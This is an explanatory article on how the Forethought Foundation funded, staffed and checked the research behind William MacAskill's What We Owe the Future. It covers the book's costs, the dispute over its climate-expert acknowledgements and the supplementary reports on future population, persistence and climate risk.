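# The Forethought Foundation's research support for William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future

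## What was the Forethought Foundation, and why did a book project sit inside it?

The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research was a small British research and grant-making organisation, directed by the philosopher William MacAskill, that operated from 2018 to 2024. Global priorities research is the academic study of how to use limited resources to improve the world as much as possible. The foundation paid stipends to graduate students and made grants to researchers. It also hosted the team that worked with MacAskill on *What We Owe the Future*, a book for general readers. MacAskill has written that the team, in total, put more work into the book than he did.

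Basic Books published *What We Owe the Future* in the United States on 16 August 2022, and Oneworld published a British edition in September. In it, MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". He calls this the weak form of the idea. The book does not rest on a stronger form, which holds that long-run effects matter most in today's most important choices. The first of its five parts presents the argument that future people count morally as much as people alive now, that there may be a very large number of them, and that present actions can change how their lives go. Part two covers lasting changes in a civilisation's values, with one chapter on moral change, which uses the abolition of slavery as its main case, and one on value lock-in, an event that makes a single value system persist for an extremely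 long time. Part three covers the threats of extinction, civilisational collapse and technological stagnation. Part four is about how bad the end of humanity would be, which depends on whether it is good to bring happy people into existence and whether the future is likely to be good. Part five covers the practical matter of choosing problems, careers and donations.

### The 2018 plan

MacAskill announced the foundation in late 2018, after developing it with Laura Pomarius inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The foundation's main purpose was to complement the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that MacAskill had cofounded the year before. The institute ran programmes for researchers who came to Oxford, while the foundation would pay for work done elsewhere,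 at first in philosophy and economics. It would also give the institute practical help, such as looking after its visitors and advising on strategy.

The foundation wanted research on whether altruists should care above all about the very long-term effects of their actions, and it invited both criticism and defences of that idea. It also welcomed work on what the idea would imply for decisions today, and studies of any subject that matters for the very long-term future, even if they didn't address longtermism itself. A book like MacAskill's fits this description easily, except that the foundation set out to promote academic work and the book was intended for the general public.

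The first team had four people. MacAskill was director and Pomarius assistant director, with Aron Vallinder as research fellow in philosophy and Philip Trammell as research fellow in economics. The foundation planned to spend a total of £1.12 million to £1.47 million in 2019 and 2020. This included £650,000 to £1 million for programmes (fellowships, small research grants and doctoral scholarships), £300,000 for staff and contractors, and £170,000 for rent, travel, software and training. MacAskill set a fundraising target of £1.5 million, of which the foundation had already raised £450,000. The budget excluded larger research grants because the foundation expected to arrange those by recommending projects directly to major donors. More than half of the planned money was for students and researchers, and the published outline had no line for a book.

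The Global Priorities Fellowship was the largest of the early programmes open to applicants. It offered master's and doctoral students £5,000 a year, an annual meeting in Oxford, and the chance to apply for full funding of their degree. The programme continued while the book was in preparation. The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* page for 2022 lists 37 fellows, most of them doctoral students in economics or philosophy. Some worked directly on longtermist questions, such as population ethics, the discounting of future welfare, or how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous value. Others studied income tax and sanctions, earthquake risk, or placebo treatments. None of their biographies mentions MacAskill's book, and there is no reason to count the fellows as part of its research staff.

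### Founding date and legal position

Sources give different dates for the foundation's start. The biography on the *Press* page of William MacAskill's website gives 2016. The site's *Nonprofits* list gives 2018 to 2024, as does the *Forethought Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* (2021) of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the foundation's parent charity, lists MacAskill as director of Forethought "from October 2017". He most likely took on the role in late 2017 and opened the project to the public a year later. That makes 2018 the founding date in the ordinary sense, and 2016 looks like a mistake.

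The plan in 2018 was to set the foundation up as an independent UK charity during 2019, but this did not happen. In March 2021 the foundation still described itself as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so it had no legal existence of its own. The Centre, itself a charity, held the foundation's money, and the Centre's trustees were responsible for what the foundation did. The foundation also relied on the Centre for administration. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* described improvements to the Centre's financial reporting, personnel and grant-making systems, and included the foundation among the projects that would benefit.

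Until August 2022, "Centre for Effective Altruism" referred both to the charity and to one of several projects within it. On 17 August, the day after the book's American publication, the charity renamed itself the Effective Ventures Foundation, and the project kept the old name. MacAskill, Forethought's director, was also a trustee of the charity that housed it until he resigned from the board in September 2023.

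### A staff built around the director

By 2021 the foundation was recruiting people whose work would centre on MacAskill. In *The Forethought Foundation is hiring!*, Luisa Rodriguez (2021) advertised for a chief of staff, an executive assistant and possibly one or more research fellows. The chief of staff would manage the other team members and contractors, and advise MacAskill on strategy, prioritisation and productivity. The assistant would schedule his meetings, handle traditional and social media, write and edit copy, and keep the foundation's database of contacts.

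The research posts were more loosely defined. Fellows would help to set the research agenda, could come from philosophy, economics, history or another relevant field, and could write for other researchers or for a broader audience. Rodriguez did not mention the book, so the notice is not evidence that the foundation hired anyone specifically to work on it. It does show that two of the three kinds of post existed to support or extend MacAskill's work, and he was writing the book at the time.

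For the year to June 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism's trustees listed among Forethought's objectives support for academic research on topics of long-term importance, including MacAskill's forthcoming book. Progress on the manuscript was the only achievement they reported for Forethought that year. A year later, Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) now described Forethought's purpose as promoting and communicating both academic and non-academic work, and presenting the ideas of effective altruism and longtermism in the media as well as in universities. "Finalising, publishing and marketing" the book now came first among its objectives, ahead of the fellowship.

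None of these documents records a decision to put the book inside the foundation. The most likely explanation is that it was practical, because MacAskill already ran an organisation that worked on the book's subject, employed researchers, and had a larger charity to handle payroll and contracts. The foundation's stated mission then widened to include a popular book and its publicity.

### What the book cost

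Effective Ventures' accounts cover Forethought's spending in some detail, but they don't separate the research for the book from everything else. The totals break down as follows.

| Forethought's spending | Year to June 2021 | Year to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | £160,251 | £2,621,385 |
| Grants | £258,080 | £851,806 |
| Support costs | £206,680 | £476,303 |
| Total | £625,011 | £3,949,494 |

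The first total is roughly what the 2018 plan implied for a single year. The second is more than six times as large, partly because the 2022 figures include spending by the charity's American sister organisation and the 2021 figures do not. Spending on the British side alone still rose threefold, to about £1.96 million in the year to June 2022, going by the comparison figures in Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023).

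Marketing accounts for most of the growth. It cost £1,660,504 in the year to June 2022, or 42% of Forethought's spending, all before the book went on sale. The accounts do not attribute the whole sum to the book, but the trustees named no other product that Forethought was marketing. They also noted that the American organisation had paid some of the book's marketing costs. Direct spending on salaries, other staff costs and contractors was about £782,000 in the same year, less than half the marketing cost, and that money also paid for people who ran grants and publicity.

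The research may have cost more than £782,000. Much of it was done in earlier years, while the manuscript was taking shape, and some of the grants may have paid for relevant work. The figure also excludes MacAskill's own time, because he was a trustee and the charity did not pay its trustees. The accounts also don't record hours worked. They show that Forethought spent heavily on publicity for the book and modestly by comparison on its research team, but they don't show the full cost of the research.

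Forethought spent more than it received in the year to June 2022. It began the year with £769,374, took in £1,103,053 and ended with a deficit of £2,077,067. A grant that arrived after the year's end covered the deficit, and Effective Ventures did not name the donor. In the following year the Centre for Effective Altruism transferred £1,316,240 to Forethought. Effective Ventures explained that an equal transfer went the other way between the two projects' American funds, so the transfers moved Forethought's money to Britain rather than subsidising it. The charity recorded £119,614 in royalties from the book in the year to June 2023, about 7% of the previous year's marketing bill.

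Outside funders have published little about the book. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker and the charity's biggest funder, recommended £278,488 for the foundation. Its grant page, *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research*, lists the purpose as promoting academic research on global priorities and doesn't mention a book. A separate Open Philanthropy grant of $80,500 went to Michael West for an essay contest about *What We Owe the Future*, to cover prizes, judging, marketing and distribution of copies of the book.

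### From the foundation to Forethought

After the book was published, the foundation spent the year to June 2023 promoting the paperback and translations in Sweden, Germany, Spain and Finland, and began research on the governance of artificial intelligence. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024), the next year Forethought did exploratory research on how to navigate a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI, made this its new central focus, and recruited new staff, including an executive director.

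The result was an AI research group called simply Forethought, which started work in mid-2024 and launched publicly in early 2025. Its cofounders are MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Dalton had been executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism while MacAskill was writing the book. The group considered about 500 names but liked none better than the old one, and it apologised for the confusion.

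The charity's trustees regarded the old foundation and Forethought as one continuous project. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) records that the project left the charity on 28 February 2025. MacAskill had planned for it to become independent in 2019, about six years earlier, and its purpose had changed by the time it did. Forethought's founders regard it as a new project with a new team. They built it out of the old foundation to get its operations started, and they describe the continuity as mainly legal and administrative. They have wound down the fellowship and the foundation's other public activities. At its launch, Forethought had enough money to last until about March 2026, from two wealthy donors it did not name.

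The founders' account is more useful to readers interested in the book. Forethought inherited the foundation's name and legal entity. MacAskill also came over from the foundation and is now a senior research fellow there, writing mostly about AI. Forethought began about two years after *What We Owe the Future* was published, and its AI research did not contribute to the book.

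## Who did the research, and how was it checked?

On the book's launch day, 16 August 2022, MacAskill wrote that he had put about three and a half times as much work into it as into *Doing Good Better*, his earlier book on effective altruism. If that is right, and his team did put in even more work than he did, *What We Owe the Future* took at least seven times the work he had put into the earlier book. He gave no hours, and he counted all of the team's work together. Some of that work may well have been management and support, so the team didn't necessarily do more of the research than MacAskill did.

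### The nine team members

MacAskill named nine people who had been on the team "at different times". Three of them, Laura Pomarius, Luisa Rodriguez and Aron Vallinder, are also known to have done other work at the foundation. The other six were John Halstead, Max Daniel, Stephen Clare, Eirin Evjen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Frankie Andersen-Wood. His list is alphabetical and doesn't show anyone's role or how large the team was at any one time.

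Halstead's part is the clearest. He worked on climate change, and in 2021 he began writing a book-length report, *Climate change and longtermism*, as part of the research for the book. Until 2019 he was head of applied research at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

Vallinder, the foundation's first research fellow in philosophy, was also a researcher, but his title doesn't show which chapters he worked on. Pomarius was assistant director, a management post. Rodriguez wrote the 2021 hiring notice, so she had some part in running the foundation, but she may also have done research.

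MacAskill's list does not give the roles of Andersen-Wood, Aschenbrenner, Clare, Daniel and Evjen. The 2021 notice offered both support and research posts, and any of the five could have held either, so the nine people listed cannot all be counted as researchers. The list also cannot be treated as a staff register, because MacAskill called these people his team and did not say who employed them. Not everyone at the foundation worked on the book. Philip Trammell, its first research fellow in economics, is not on the list.

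MacAskill thanked several other people for more specific help:

- Joao Fabiano, for fact-checking and the bibliography
- Joe Carlsmith, for strategy and style
- A.J. Jacobs, for storytelling
- Taylor Jones, for graphic design
- Fin Moorhouse and Ketan Ramakrishnan, for writing around the launch
- Abie Rohrig, for running the publicity campaign

Only Fabiano's job clearly involved checking the book's facts. Rohrig joined after the book was written, and the work by Moorhouse and Ramakrishnan was also for the launch, so this list is not evidence that any of the three contributed to the book's research.

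### Fact-checkers and outside experts

Fabiano, who worked on the project, checked the book's facts, and the team also sent material to outside specialists. MacAskill mentioned dozens of academic consultants and advisers, and dozens more expert reviewers. Halstead later put the number of experts at about 106.

That figure may count requests rather than replies. Halstead wrote in *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* (2022) that the team had "consulted" around 106 experts, but an unsigned comment on the Bulletin's website, evidently from someone on the team, reads "we asked 106 experts for feedback on the book." At least one climate scientist whom the team approached had no time to help, so the number who gave advice could be somewhat lower.

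One of the climate experts described their review in a public thread in November 2022. The team had made clear that they wanted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* reviewed, and they asked specifically about emissions scenarios and which ones researchers in the field now consider most plausible. The reviewer thought MacAskill had represented the field well, given the limited space and general audience.

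This reviewer saw the job as commenting on the science in their own field, and did not think it was a reviewer's place to challenge MacAskill's moral conclusions. The reviewer also declined to judge whether the book had interpreted research on crops correctly, because that was outside their field. This is a sensible way to check a book that covers so many subjects, but it means that an expert named in the acknowledgements may have advised on only a few paragraphs. Directly after thanking the specialists, MacAskill warned that they "don't necessarily agree with the claims I make in the book", and he took responsibility for all errors.

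### What readers can check

Much of the research behind the book is public, though the reviewers' comments are not. The print and e-book editions include only some of the notes. The book's *Resources* page links to the full set online, along with a bibliography and the supplementary reports. Readers can also download the references for the online notes as a library for Zotero, a free citation manager.

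For example, MacAskill opens the book by asking readers to imagine living the life of every human who has ever lived, one after another, starting about 300,000 years ago. According to the note on this passage in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, some sources put the origin of *Homo sapiens* at 200,000 years ago, but the expert consensus is now 300,000. The note cites three scientific papers, published in 2017 and 2018, and personal communication with the researchers Marlize Lombard, Chris Stringer and Mattias Jakobsson on 26 April 2021. Stringer co-wrote one of the papers, so the team had checked its reading of the literature with one of the researchers behind it.

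A reader can look up the papers and decide whether they support the date. The correspondence is harder to check, since the note gives the names and the date but not what the researchers wrote. That hardly matters here, because the note also cites published papers for the claim. If a note relied on personal communication alone, the reader would have to trust MacAskill's account of it.

The notes also show where confident-looking numbers come from. Chapter 1 uses a figure of about 500 million years for how long the Earth will remain habitable for humans, which is MacAskill's own deliberately cautious choice and not a result from a single paper. The note cites one estimate of 1.3 billion years and another range of 0.8 to 1.3 billion years for complex life. According to the note, MacAskill chose a lower figure because scientists are unsure which change, such as plants running out of carbon dioxide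 or the oceans evaporating, will come first.

Some of the history rests on much thinner evidence. MacAskill estimates that around 10 to 20 percent of people were enslaved in many agricultural societies, and he acknowledges that any such estimate involves guesswork. He assumes that a similar proportion were slaveholders, and tests this against the United States in 1830, when the South had about two million enslaved people and 224,000 recorded slaveholders, a ratio of about nine to one. If everyone in a slaveholder's household counts as a slaveholder, and households had more than five people, the ratio falls to about two to one. MacAskill adds that the South probably had an unusually high ratio of owners to enslaved people, so the American case only weakly supports a worldwide estimate.

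The checking did not catch everything. Another note to the introduction describes a scenario in which the population falls to a tenth of its present size, about 775 million people, and humanity survives for a million years. That gives 775 trillion years of future life. The 3.7 trillion years that people have lived so far are about 0.5% of that total, but the note reverses the comparison and gives the future as about 0.5% of the past. The mistake is only in the wording, and the correct version supports MacAskill's point that most of human experience may still lie ahead.

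The notes show what evidence supports the book's claims, but not whether MacAskill or one of his researchers found it. MacAskill wrote them in the first person, and none of the notes to the introduction credits a team member with a particular finding.

### The dispute over the climate experts

The book's acknowledgements thanked 30 scientists and one research group for help on climate change, and three months after publication they became the subject of a public argument. On 22 November 2022, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons, climate change and other man-made dangers, published an article by Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who had often criticised longtermism. *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Torres 2022) argued that MacAskill had played down the danger of extreme warming. Torres had also written to scientists named in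 the acknowledgements, and alleged that the team had never consulted five of them.

The charge was serious because it implied that MacAskill had claimed expert support he didn't have. Halstead replied in an open letter to Dawn Stover, the magazine's contributing editor for climate. He said that the team had consulted four of the five, and that it had contacted the fifth, who did not have time to give feedback, but credited that person by mistake. He promised to correct the acknowledgements in future editions.

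Halstead also objected to how the magazine had handled the allegation. Stover had asked the team about it before publication, and MacAskill had told her by email that it was wrong. The Bulletin published it anyway and then repeated it on Twitter. Halstead asked for a correction and an apology, but by his account the magazine refused both, saying that an editor's note on the article already gave readers balance. The note contradicted the allegation, which stayed in the article. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) labelled the piece as opinion in its newsletter of 28 November.

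The published evidence doesn't fully settle who was right about the four scientists. Halstead offered to provide proof of the consultations, but his letter neither includes it nor names the scientists. He was also defending his own work, since he had led the climate research and Torres had criticised him too. But the public knows what the five said mainly through Torres.

Two other scientists whom MacAskill had thanked gave their own accounts. The emissions expert quoted above confirmed having reviewed a chapter and rejected the suggestion that reviewers hadn't known what they were reviewing. This expert had ignored Torres's request for comment, suspecting it was not made in good faith. The other scientist, Peter Watson, said that Torres had not contacted him, although Torres claimed to have written to all the scientists on the list. These statements don't show what happened with the disputed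 five, but they are reasons to be careful with Torres's survey.

Halstead's version is more likely. He admitted one specific error and offered evidence for the rest, and by his account the Bulletin defended its editor's note but not the truth of the allegation. There may also have been honest confusion, since a scientist who had answered a short technical question a year or more earlier might not remember it as advice on a book.

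Whether the team consulted these people does not settle whether the book is right about climate change. The passage that drew most criticism is about an unlikely worst case, in which humanity burns all the fossil fuel it can recover. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes part of the discussion at length. MacAskill writes that warming of seven to ten degrees would do "enormous harm" to tropical countries and would be "a colossal injustice", but that it is hard to see how it could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. His "best guess" is that even with fifteen degrees of warming, most regions would still be below the "lethal limits" for crops.

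Torres sent the section on agriculture to several researchers. *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), a blog post very hostile to MacAskill, reproduces two of their answers. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, called the claim about fifteen degrees "complete nonsense" and pointed out that three degrees would already cause major problems for farming. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of civilisations at Cambridge, objected that the survival of agriculture in some parts of the world would not rule out collapse, because ten degrees of warming would also displace billions of people and expose billions to lethal heat.

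A reader commenting on Torres's article made a more precise objection after looking up MacAskill's source, a 2015 risk assessment by King and colleagues. Crops die at about 45 to 47°C. According to this reader, the assessment focused mainly on a much lower range, about 30 to 34°C, at which heat during flowering can destroy nearly the whole harvest even though the plants survive. If that is a fair reading, MacAskill's sentence about lethal limits could be true and still give readers very little idea of whether people would have enough to eat. The consulted expert who defended the book did not answer this point, and Halstead, in his letter, left Torres's scientific criticisms for a separate reply.

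## What do the supplementary reports show, and how do they support the case for longtermism?

Halstead's climate report is one of twelve that readers can download from the book's website, and What We Owe the Future's *Supplementary Materials* page describes each of them briefly. Members of the book team wrote some of them. Others came from Oxford research institutes, from researchers whom the foundation hired, and from a forecasting company. In the order of the chapters they bear on, they are:

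- Introduction: *The scope of human experience*, by Fabiano and Clare (2023), both of whom worked on the book. How many people have ever lived, and how did they spend their time?
- Chapter 1, the case for longtermism: *How many lives does the future hold?*, by Newberry (2021), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
- Chapter 2, shaping history: *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, by MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022). MacAskill and Thomas wrote as members of the Global Priorities Institute, Vallinder as a member of the foundation. How should we value a long-lasting change?
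- Chapter 3, moral change: *Persistence*, by Sevilla (2021), with funding from the foundation. Do past events still affect people many generations later?
- Chapter 4, value lock-in: *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Could advanced AI preserve one set of values for millions of years?
- Chapter 5, extinction: *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, by Fabiano (2023). Which disaster killed the largest share of humanity?
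- Chapter 6, collapse: *Climate Change & Longtermism*, by Halstead (2022), of the book team. How bad is climate change for the long-term future?
- Chapter 6 again: Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), which puts 22 climate questions to skilled forecasters.
- Chapter 7, stagnation: *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, by Newberry (2023).
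- Chapter 9, whether the future will be good: *Vertebrate neuron counts*, by Fabiano (2023). How many neurons do different animals have?
- Chapter 9 again: *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?*, by Thomson and Halstead (2023).
- No obvious chapter: *Potatoes*, by Villalobos and Sevilla (2023). How much did the potato add to population growth?

Some of these placements are more certain than others. MacAskill cites *The scope of human experience* in a note to the introduction, and in *Visualizations of the significance - persistence - contingency framework*, Jakob (2022) places the framework in chapter 2. Most of the other placements are inferred from the reports' subjects. Shared authorship can also mislead. Thomson and Halstead report in *Violence Before Agriculture* that Thomson did 95% of the work on prehistoric violence.

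Many of the reports supply background facts. The longtermist argument depends more on four reports, which cover the size of the future, the value of lasting changes, the evidence that changes do last, and the risk from climate change.

### How many people are still to come

Newberry begins with a cautious case, in which humanity never leaves Earth. The calculation depends on how long humanity will last and how many people will live in each century.

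To estimate how long humanity will last, Newberry uses a study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. It would be surprising for humans to have survived this long if nature posed a high risk of extinction, and they estimate that the risk is probably less than 1 in 87,000 per year. That implies an expected future of at least 87,000 years. Newberry settles on one million years because mammal species typically last one to ten million years and mass extinctions happen only once every 30 to 100 million years. For population, Newberry takes the United Nations projection of about 11 billion people in 2100 and assumes that the population stays there. One million years is 10,000 centuries. At 11 billion lives per century, that makes 110 trillion lives, about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

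The million-year estimate excludes nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers that humans create. Newberry cites estimates of between 1 and 20 percent for the risk of extinction in the next century, but argues that these dangers can shorten humanity's future by at most a million years, while a civilisation that learned to protect itself might last for hundreds of millions. If humanity had a 99 percent chance of dying out almost at once and a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 million years, its expected lifespan would still be five million years. However, that figure is an average over all the possibilities, and in the most likely one there are hardly any future people.

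Newberry's larger figure is about 10³⁰ lives, a one followed by thirty zeros. It matches a scenario in which humanity settles the Solar System and some people exist as software. Three assumptions account for nearly all of the increase:

- Energy: using the Sun's whole output, instead of the small part that sustains life on Earth, multiplies the possible population by about two billion.
- Time: lasting 2.5 billion years instead of one million multiplies the total by 2,500.
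- Digital people: if each needs 20 watts, like a human brain, and they get 1 percent of the Sun's power, there could be about 2,500 times as many of them as biological people.

Space settlement therefore affects the result far more than digital minds do. Newberry gets the 2.5 billion years by treating every lifespan between one million and five billion years as equally likely and taking the average, so the figure is not much of a forecast. The upper limit is about how long the Sun has left in its main phase.

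Newberry also runs the model for a very sceptical reader, who rules out reaching other stars, gives the settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, and expects digital people to receive a trillionth of humanity's resources. The model still gives 10²⁸. Multiplying those inputs by hand gives only about 10²³, so either the model includes some very high values that raise the average or there is a mistake. Newberry calls the paper a working draft that probably contains errors. Even the lower number is about a billion times the Earth-bound estimate.

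The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry credits to Brandon Carter, is an objection to any estimate this large. If 10³⁰ people are still to come, we are among the very first people who will ever live. According to the argument, that would be surprising, so a smaller total is more likely. Newberry replies that philosophers still dispute this reasoning, and that a rival principle cancels it out because a larger total makes it more likely that any one of us would be among the people who exist. Newberry adds that the Doomsday Argument at most gives a starting probability that other evidence can change. That is fair, but much of the other evidence for the larger figure concerns what physics allows, which is a weak guide to what people will do.

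The book's argument doesn't depend on there being 10³⁰ future people, because 110 trillion is already a very large number. The book's *End Notes* on how long the Earth and the Sun will last cite published science instead of Newberry's report.

### Putting a value on a lasting change

A huge future matters to present decisions only if those decisions can affect it. MacAskill and colleagues break the value of a change into three parts. Significance is the average value the change adds per unit of time, persistence is how long the resulting state lasts, and contingency is how much of that duration depends on the action.

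In their notation, V is the total value that some feature of the world contributes and T is how long the feature lasts, given the action. The symbol Δ means the difference that the action makes. The definitions are:

- Significance = ΔV / ΔT
- Persistence = T
- Contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying the three together gives the value of the action: ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency.

Suppose a campaign wins a reform that adds 10 units of value a year for 1,000 years, but someone else would have won the same reform 10 years later. Only 10 of the 1,000 years depend on the campaign, so the reform's contingency is 0.01 and the campaign's value is 10 × 1,000 × 0.01, or 100 units. A second campaign wins a smaller reform, which adds 1 unit a year for 1,000 years and which nobody else would ever have achieved. This reform's contingency is 1, so the campaign's value is 1,000 units. The second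 campaign does ten times as much good as the first, even though its reform adds a tenth as much value each year.

The formula can't be wrong, because ΔT and T cancel out and leave ΔV on both sides, so it isn't evidence that anyone can influence the distant future. It is useful because it turns one vague claim into three questions that researchers can study separately: how much better the world would be each year, how long the improvement would last, and whether it would have happened anyway. Because of the last question, it matters to the book's argument whether the abolition of slavery was inevitable.

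The basic version works best when an action makes something last longer. If the action only makes something better, ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues therefore offer an alternative, in which contingency is the share of the total value that depends on the action.

They also warn against averaging the factors separately when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a change that would not otherwise happen has equal chances of adding 10 units of value a year for one year or 1 unit a year for ten years. It is worth 10 units either way, but multiplying the average significance by the average persistence gives about 30, three times the correct value.

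The Global Priorities Institute published the framework in September 2022, after the book came out in America. The report gives exact definitions of the three ideas, which MacAskill used more loosely in the book.

### Do changes last?

Most of the reports' evidence on cultural persistence comes from economic history. MacAskill was considering citing seven papers on the long-term effects of past events, and the foundation hired Sevilla to check them. Two are about the effects of the slave trades on Africa. The others connect the plough to gender roles, the medieval Church to modern psychology, medieval attacks on Jews to Nazi-era violence, historic trade to ethnic tolerance in South Asia, and self-government in medieval Italian cities to civic life today.

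Sevilla reran and extended the papers' analyses, looking for three kinds of evidence. The first was a link between past and present that remained after allowing for other differences between places. The second was a natural experiment, where geography or chance decided which places had the experience, to help separate cause from coincidence. The third was that the children of immigrants still showed the pattern of their parents' homeland. Since these children grew up under different institutions, this would suggest that families pass the pattern on.

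Sevilla combined the results and found that a difference of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in the historical event went with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. In the studies that tried to identify causes, the figure was 0.11. These effects are modest, since on its own a link of 0.28 would explain about 8 percent of the variation in the outcome, and a link of 0.11 about 1 percent.

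Sevilla concluded that the papers together give "moderate evidence" of long-term effects that parents pass on to their children. Sevilla could not rule out that some of the patterns only looked connected because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other for many reasons. Sevilla also had to make some difficult judgement calls, and at first treated survey respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria as outliers in a paper on the slave trade and mistrust. After Faatima Osman pointed out that Nigeria is Africa's most populous country, Sevilla agreed that it was unfair to call a quarter of the sample outliers and trusted the paper more.

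The choice of papers is also a problem, because MacAskill already thought he might cite these studies, and researchers are more likely to write about an old event that still matters than about one whose effects have disappeared. The seven papers can show that some effects last for centuries, but not how common this is.

They are weaker still as evidence about millennia. Sevilla left open whether such effects usually stay constant, fade or grow, which matters greatly over such long periods. An effect that halves every 500 years would shrink to about a thousandth of its original size after 5,000 years. The people behind these events also weren't trying to shape the distant future, so even a very persistent effect wouldn't show that anyone could have planned it.

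Villalobos and Sevilla checked research by the economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian on a different kind of lasting effect, that of the potato on population in the Old World. They accepted that the potato caused between a sixth and a quarter of the growth from 1700 to 1900. Their main worry was that potatoes grew mostly in Europe, where the population was rising for other reasons too, but their tests didn't overturn the result. A new crop can clearly change how many people live over two centuries, but this doesn't establish whether it changes how many live in the year 10,000.

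### The risk from climate change

Persistence is much easier to establish in the physical world. Halstead calls climate change "a proof of concept of longtermism" because carbon dioxide concentrations take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels unless people remove the gas. On current policy, he expects the sea to rise by about 75 centimetres this century and by 10 metres over 10,000 years.

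Halstead's estimates of warming are fairly reassuring. On current policy, he puts the most likely level at 2.7°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with about a 5 percent chance of 4°C and well below a 1 percent chance of 6°C. Earlier estimates had put the chance of 6°C above 10 percent. If humanity burned all the fossil fuel it could recover, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. He considers burning that much very unlikely, since it would take big advances in coal mining and a sharp slowdown in clean energy.

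He then tries to estimate the risk to humanity's survival. The most plausible direct route to extinction is a runaway greenhouse effect, but models suggest this would need carbon dioxide above 3,000 parts per million, more than burning all recoverable fossil fuels could produce. The planet has also been more than 17°C hotter without all life dying out. Halstead built several models and struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time. For indirect risks, mainly war between great powers, his best guess is also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get the estimate above 1 in 1,000.

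These numbers are much more precise than the evidence behind them. Halstead acknowledges that there is almost no research on some of the inputs to his war model, and that the better economic models leave out tipping points, where a small amount of extra warming sets off a large change. In one case he describes, some models suggest that above 1,200 parts per million, changes in clouds could add 8°C to the 5°C of warming that would already have happened. He thinks this could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people, though he finds it hard to see how concentrations would get that high.

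When the risk is this small, the chance that the models are wrong may be larger than the risk they estimate. A commenter on *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* broadly agreed with Halstead but doubted that this kind of reasoning could make anyone more than 99.9 percent confident. This is a good objection to the figure of 1 in 100,000, but a much weaker one to the claim that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction.

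Readers of Halstead's own post raised more specific problems. One, whom Halstead addresses as Noah, noticed that the report's figure for carbon in permafrost, about 1 trillion tonnes, covers only the top three metres of soil. The paper that Halstead cites implies 1.73 to 1.98 trillion tonnes when deeper layers are included. Noah also asked what a sudden release of methane would do, and why the discussion of sea level left out Greenland. Halstead's reply answered only part of this criticism. He agreed that many tipping points are missing from the models used by the UN's climate panel, and said that his report already recognised deep uncertainty about sea level if warming exceeds 3°C. Another commenter thought the expert reviewers looked impressive but couldn't tell how Halstead had chosen them, and suggested paying someone to spend one to three months looking for faults.

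In the passage on extreme warming that Schliesser quotes from the book, MacAskill also admits that most research covers warming of less than five degrees and that nobody knows what a world more than seven degrees warmer would be like. If few people have studied the question, the lack of a known route to collapse is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Schliesser accepts that MacAskill wrote the book partly to build a movement, and that it can't be held to the standards of a journal article. But Halstead's report is meant to be the detailed version, and it also has little evidence on warming above about 4.4°C.

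The forecasting project partly filled this gap. The foundation commissioned *Superforecasting Long-term Risks and Climate Change* and launched it with the book, according to the report's EA Forum summary. The 1,377 forecasts came from 51 of Good Judgment's "superforecasters", people whose past predictions were among the most accurate 1 to 2 percent in large forecasting tournaments. Ten subject experts commented halfway through. The 22 questions covered emissions, food, heat, floods, storms, drought, the Amazon, solar power and extinction. Five were about a world that is 7°C warmer by 2100.

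The forecasters sounded more pessimistic about emissions than Halstead did. He expected climate policy to get stronger, while many of them expected political division and weak international cooperation to continue until 2050. Just under a third thought climate policy would help bring emissions down by then. They were more hopeful about food in the short term, with a starting point for 2023 of a world cereal yield of 4.1 to 4.25 tonnes per hectare, up from 4.07 in 2020.

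Good Judgment earned its reputation on questions that are resolved fairly soon, so its record is little evidence of how accurate its forecasts for 2100 are. The final two questions, on whether climate change will help to cause human extinction by 2100 or 2300, are especially hard to learn from, because no one would be alive to score a forecast that proved too optimistic. The finished report is dated 15 August 2022, the day before the book's American publication, so it came too late to change the printed text.

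Halstead still ranks climate change below engineered viruses, advanced AI and nuclear war as a use of extra money and effort. He considers those risks larger, and neglected compared with climate change, on which he says society spends about $1 trillion. He would like the other risks to get similar attention, but he isn't arguing for less spending on climate.

### Weak and strong longtermism

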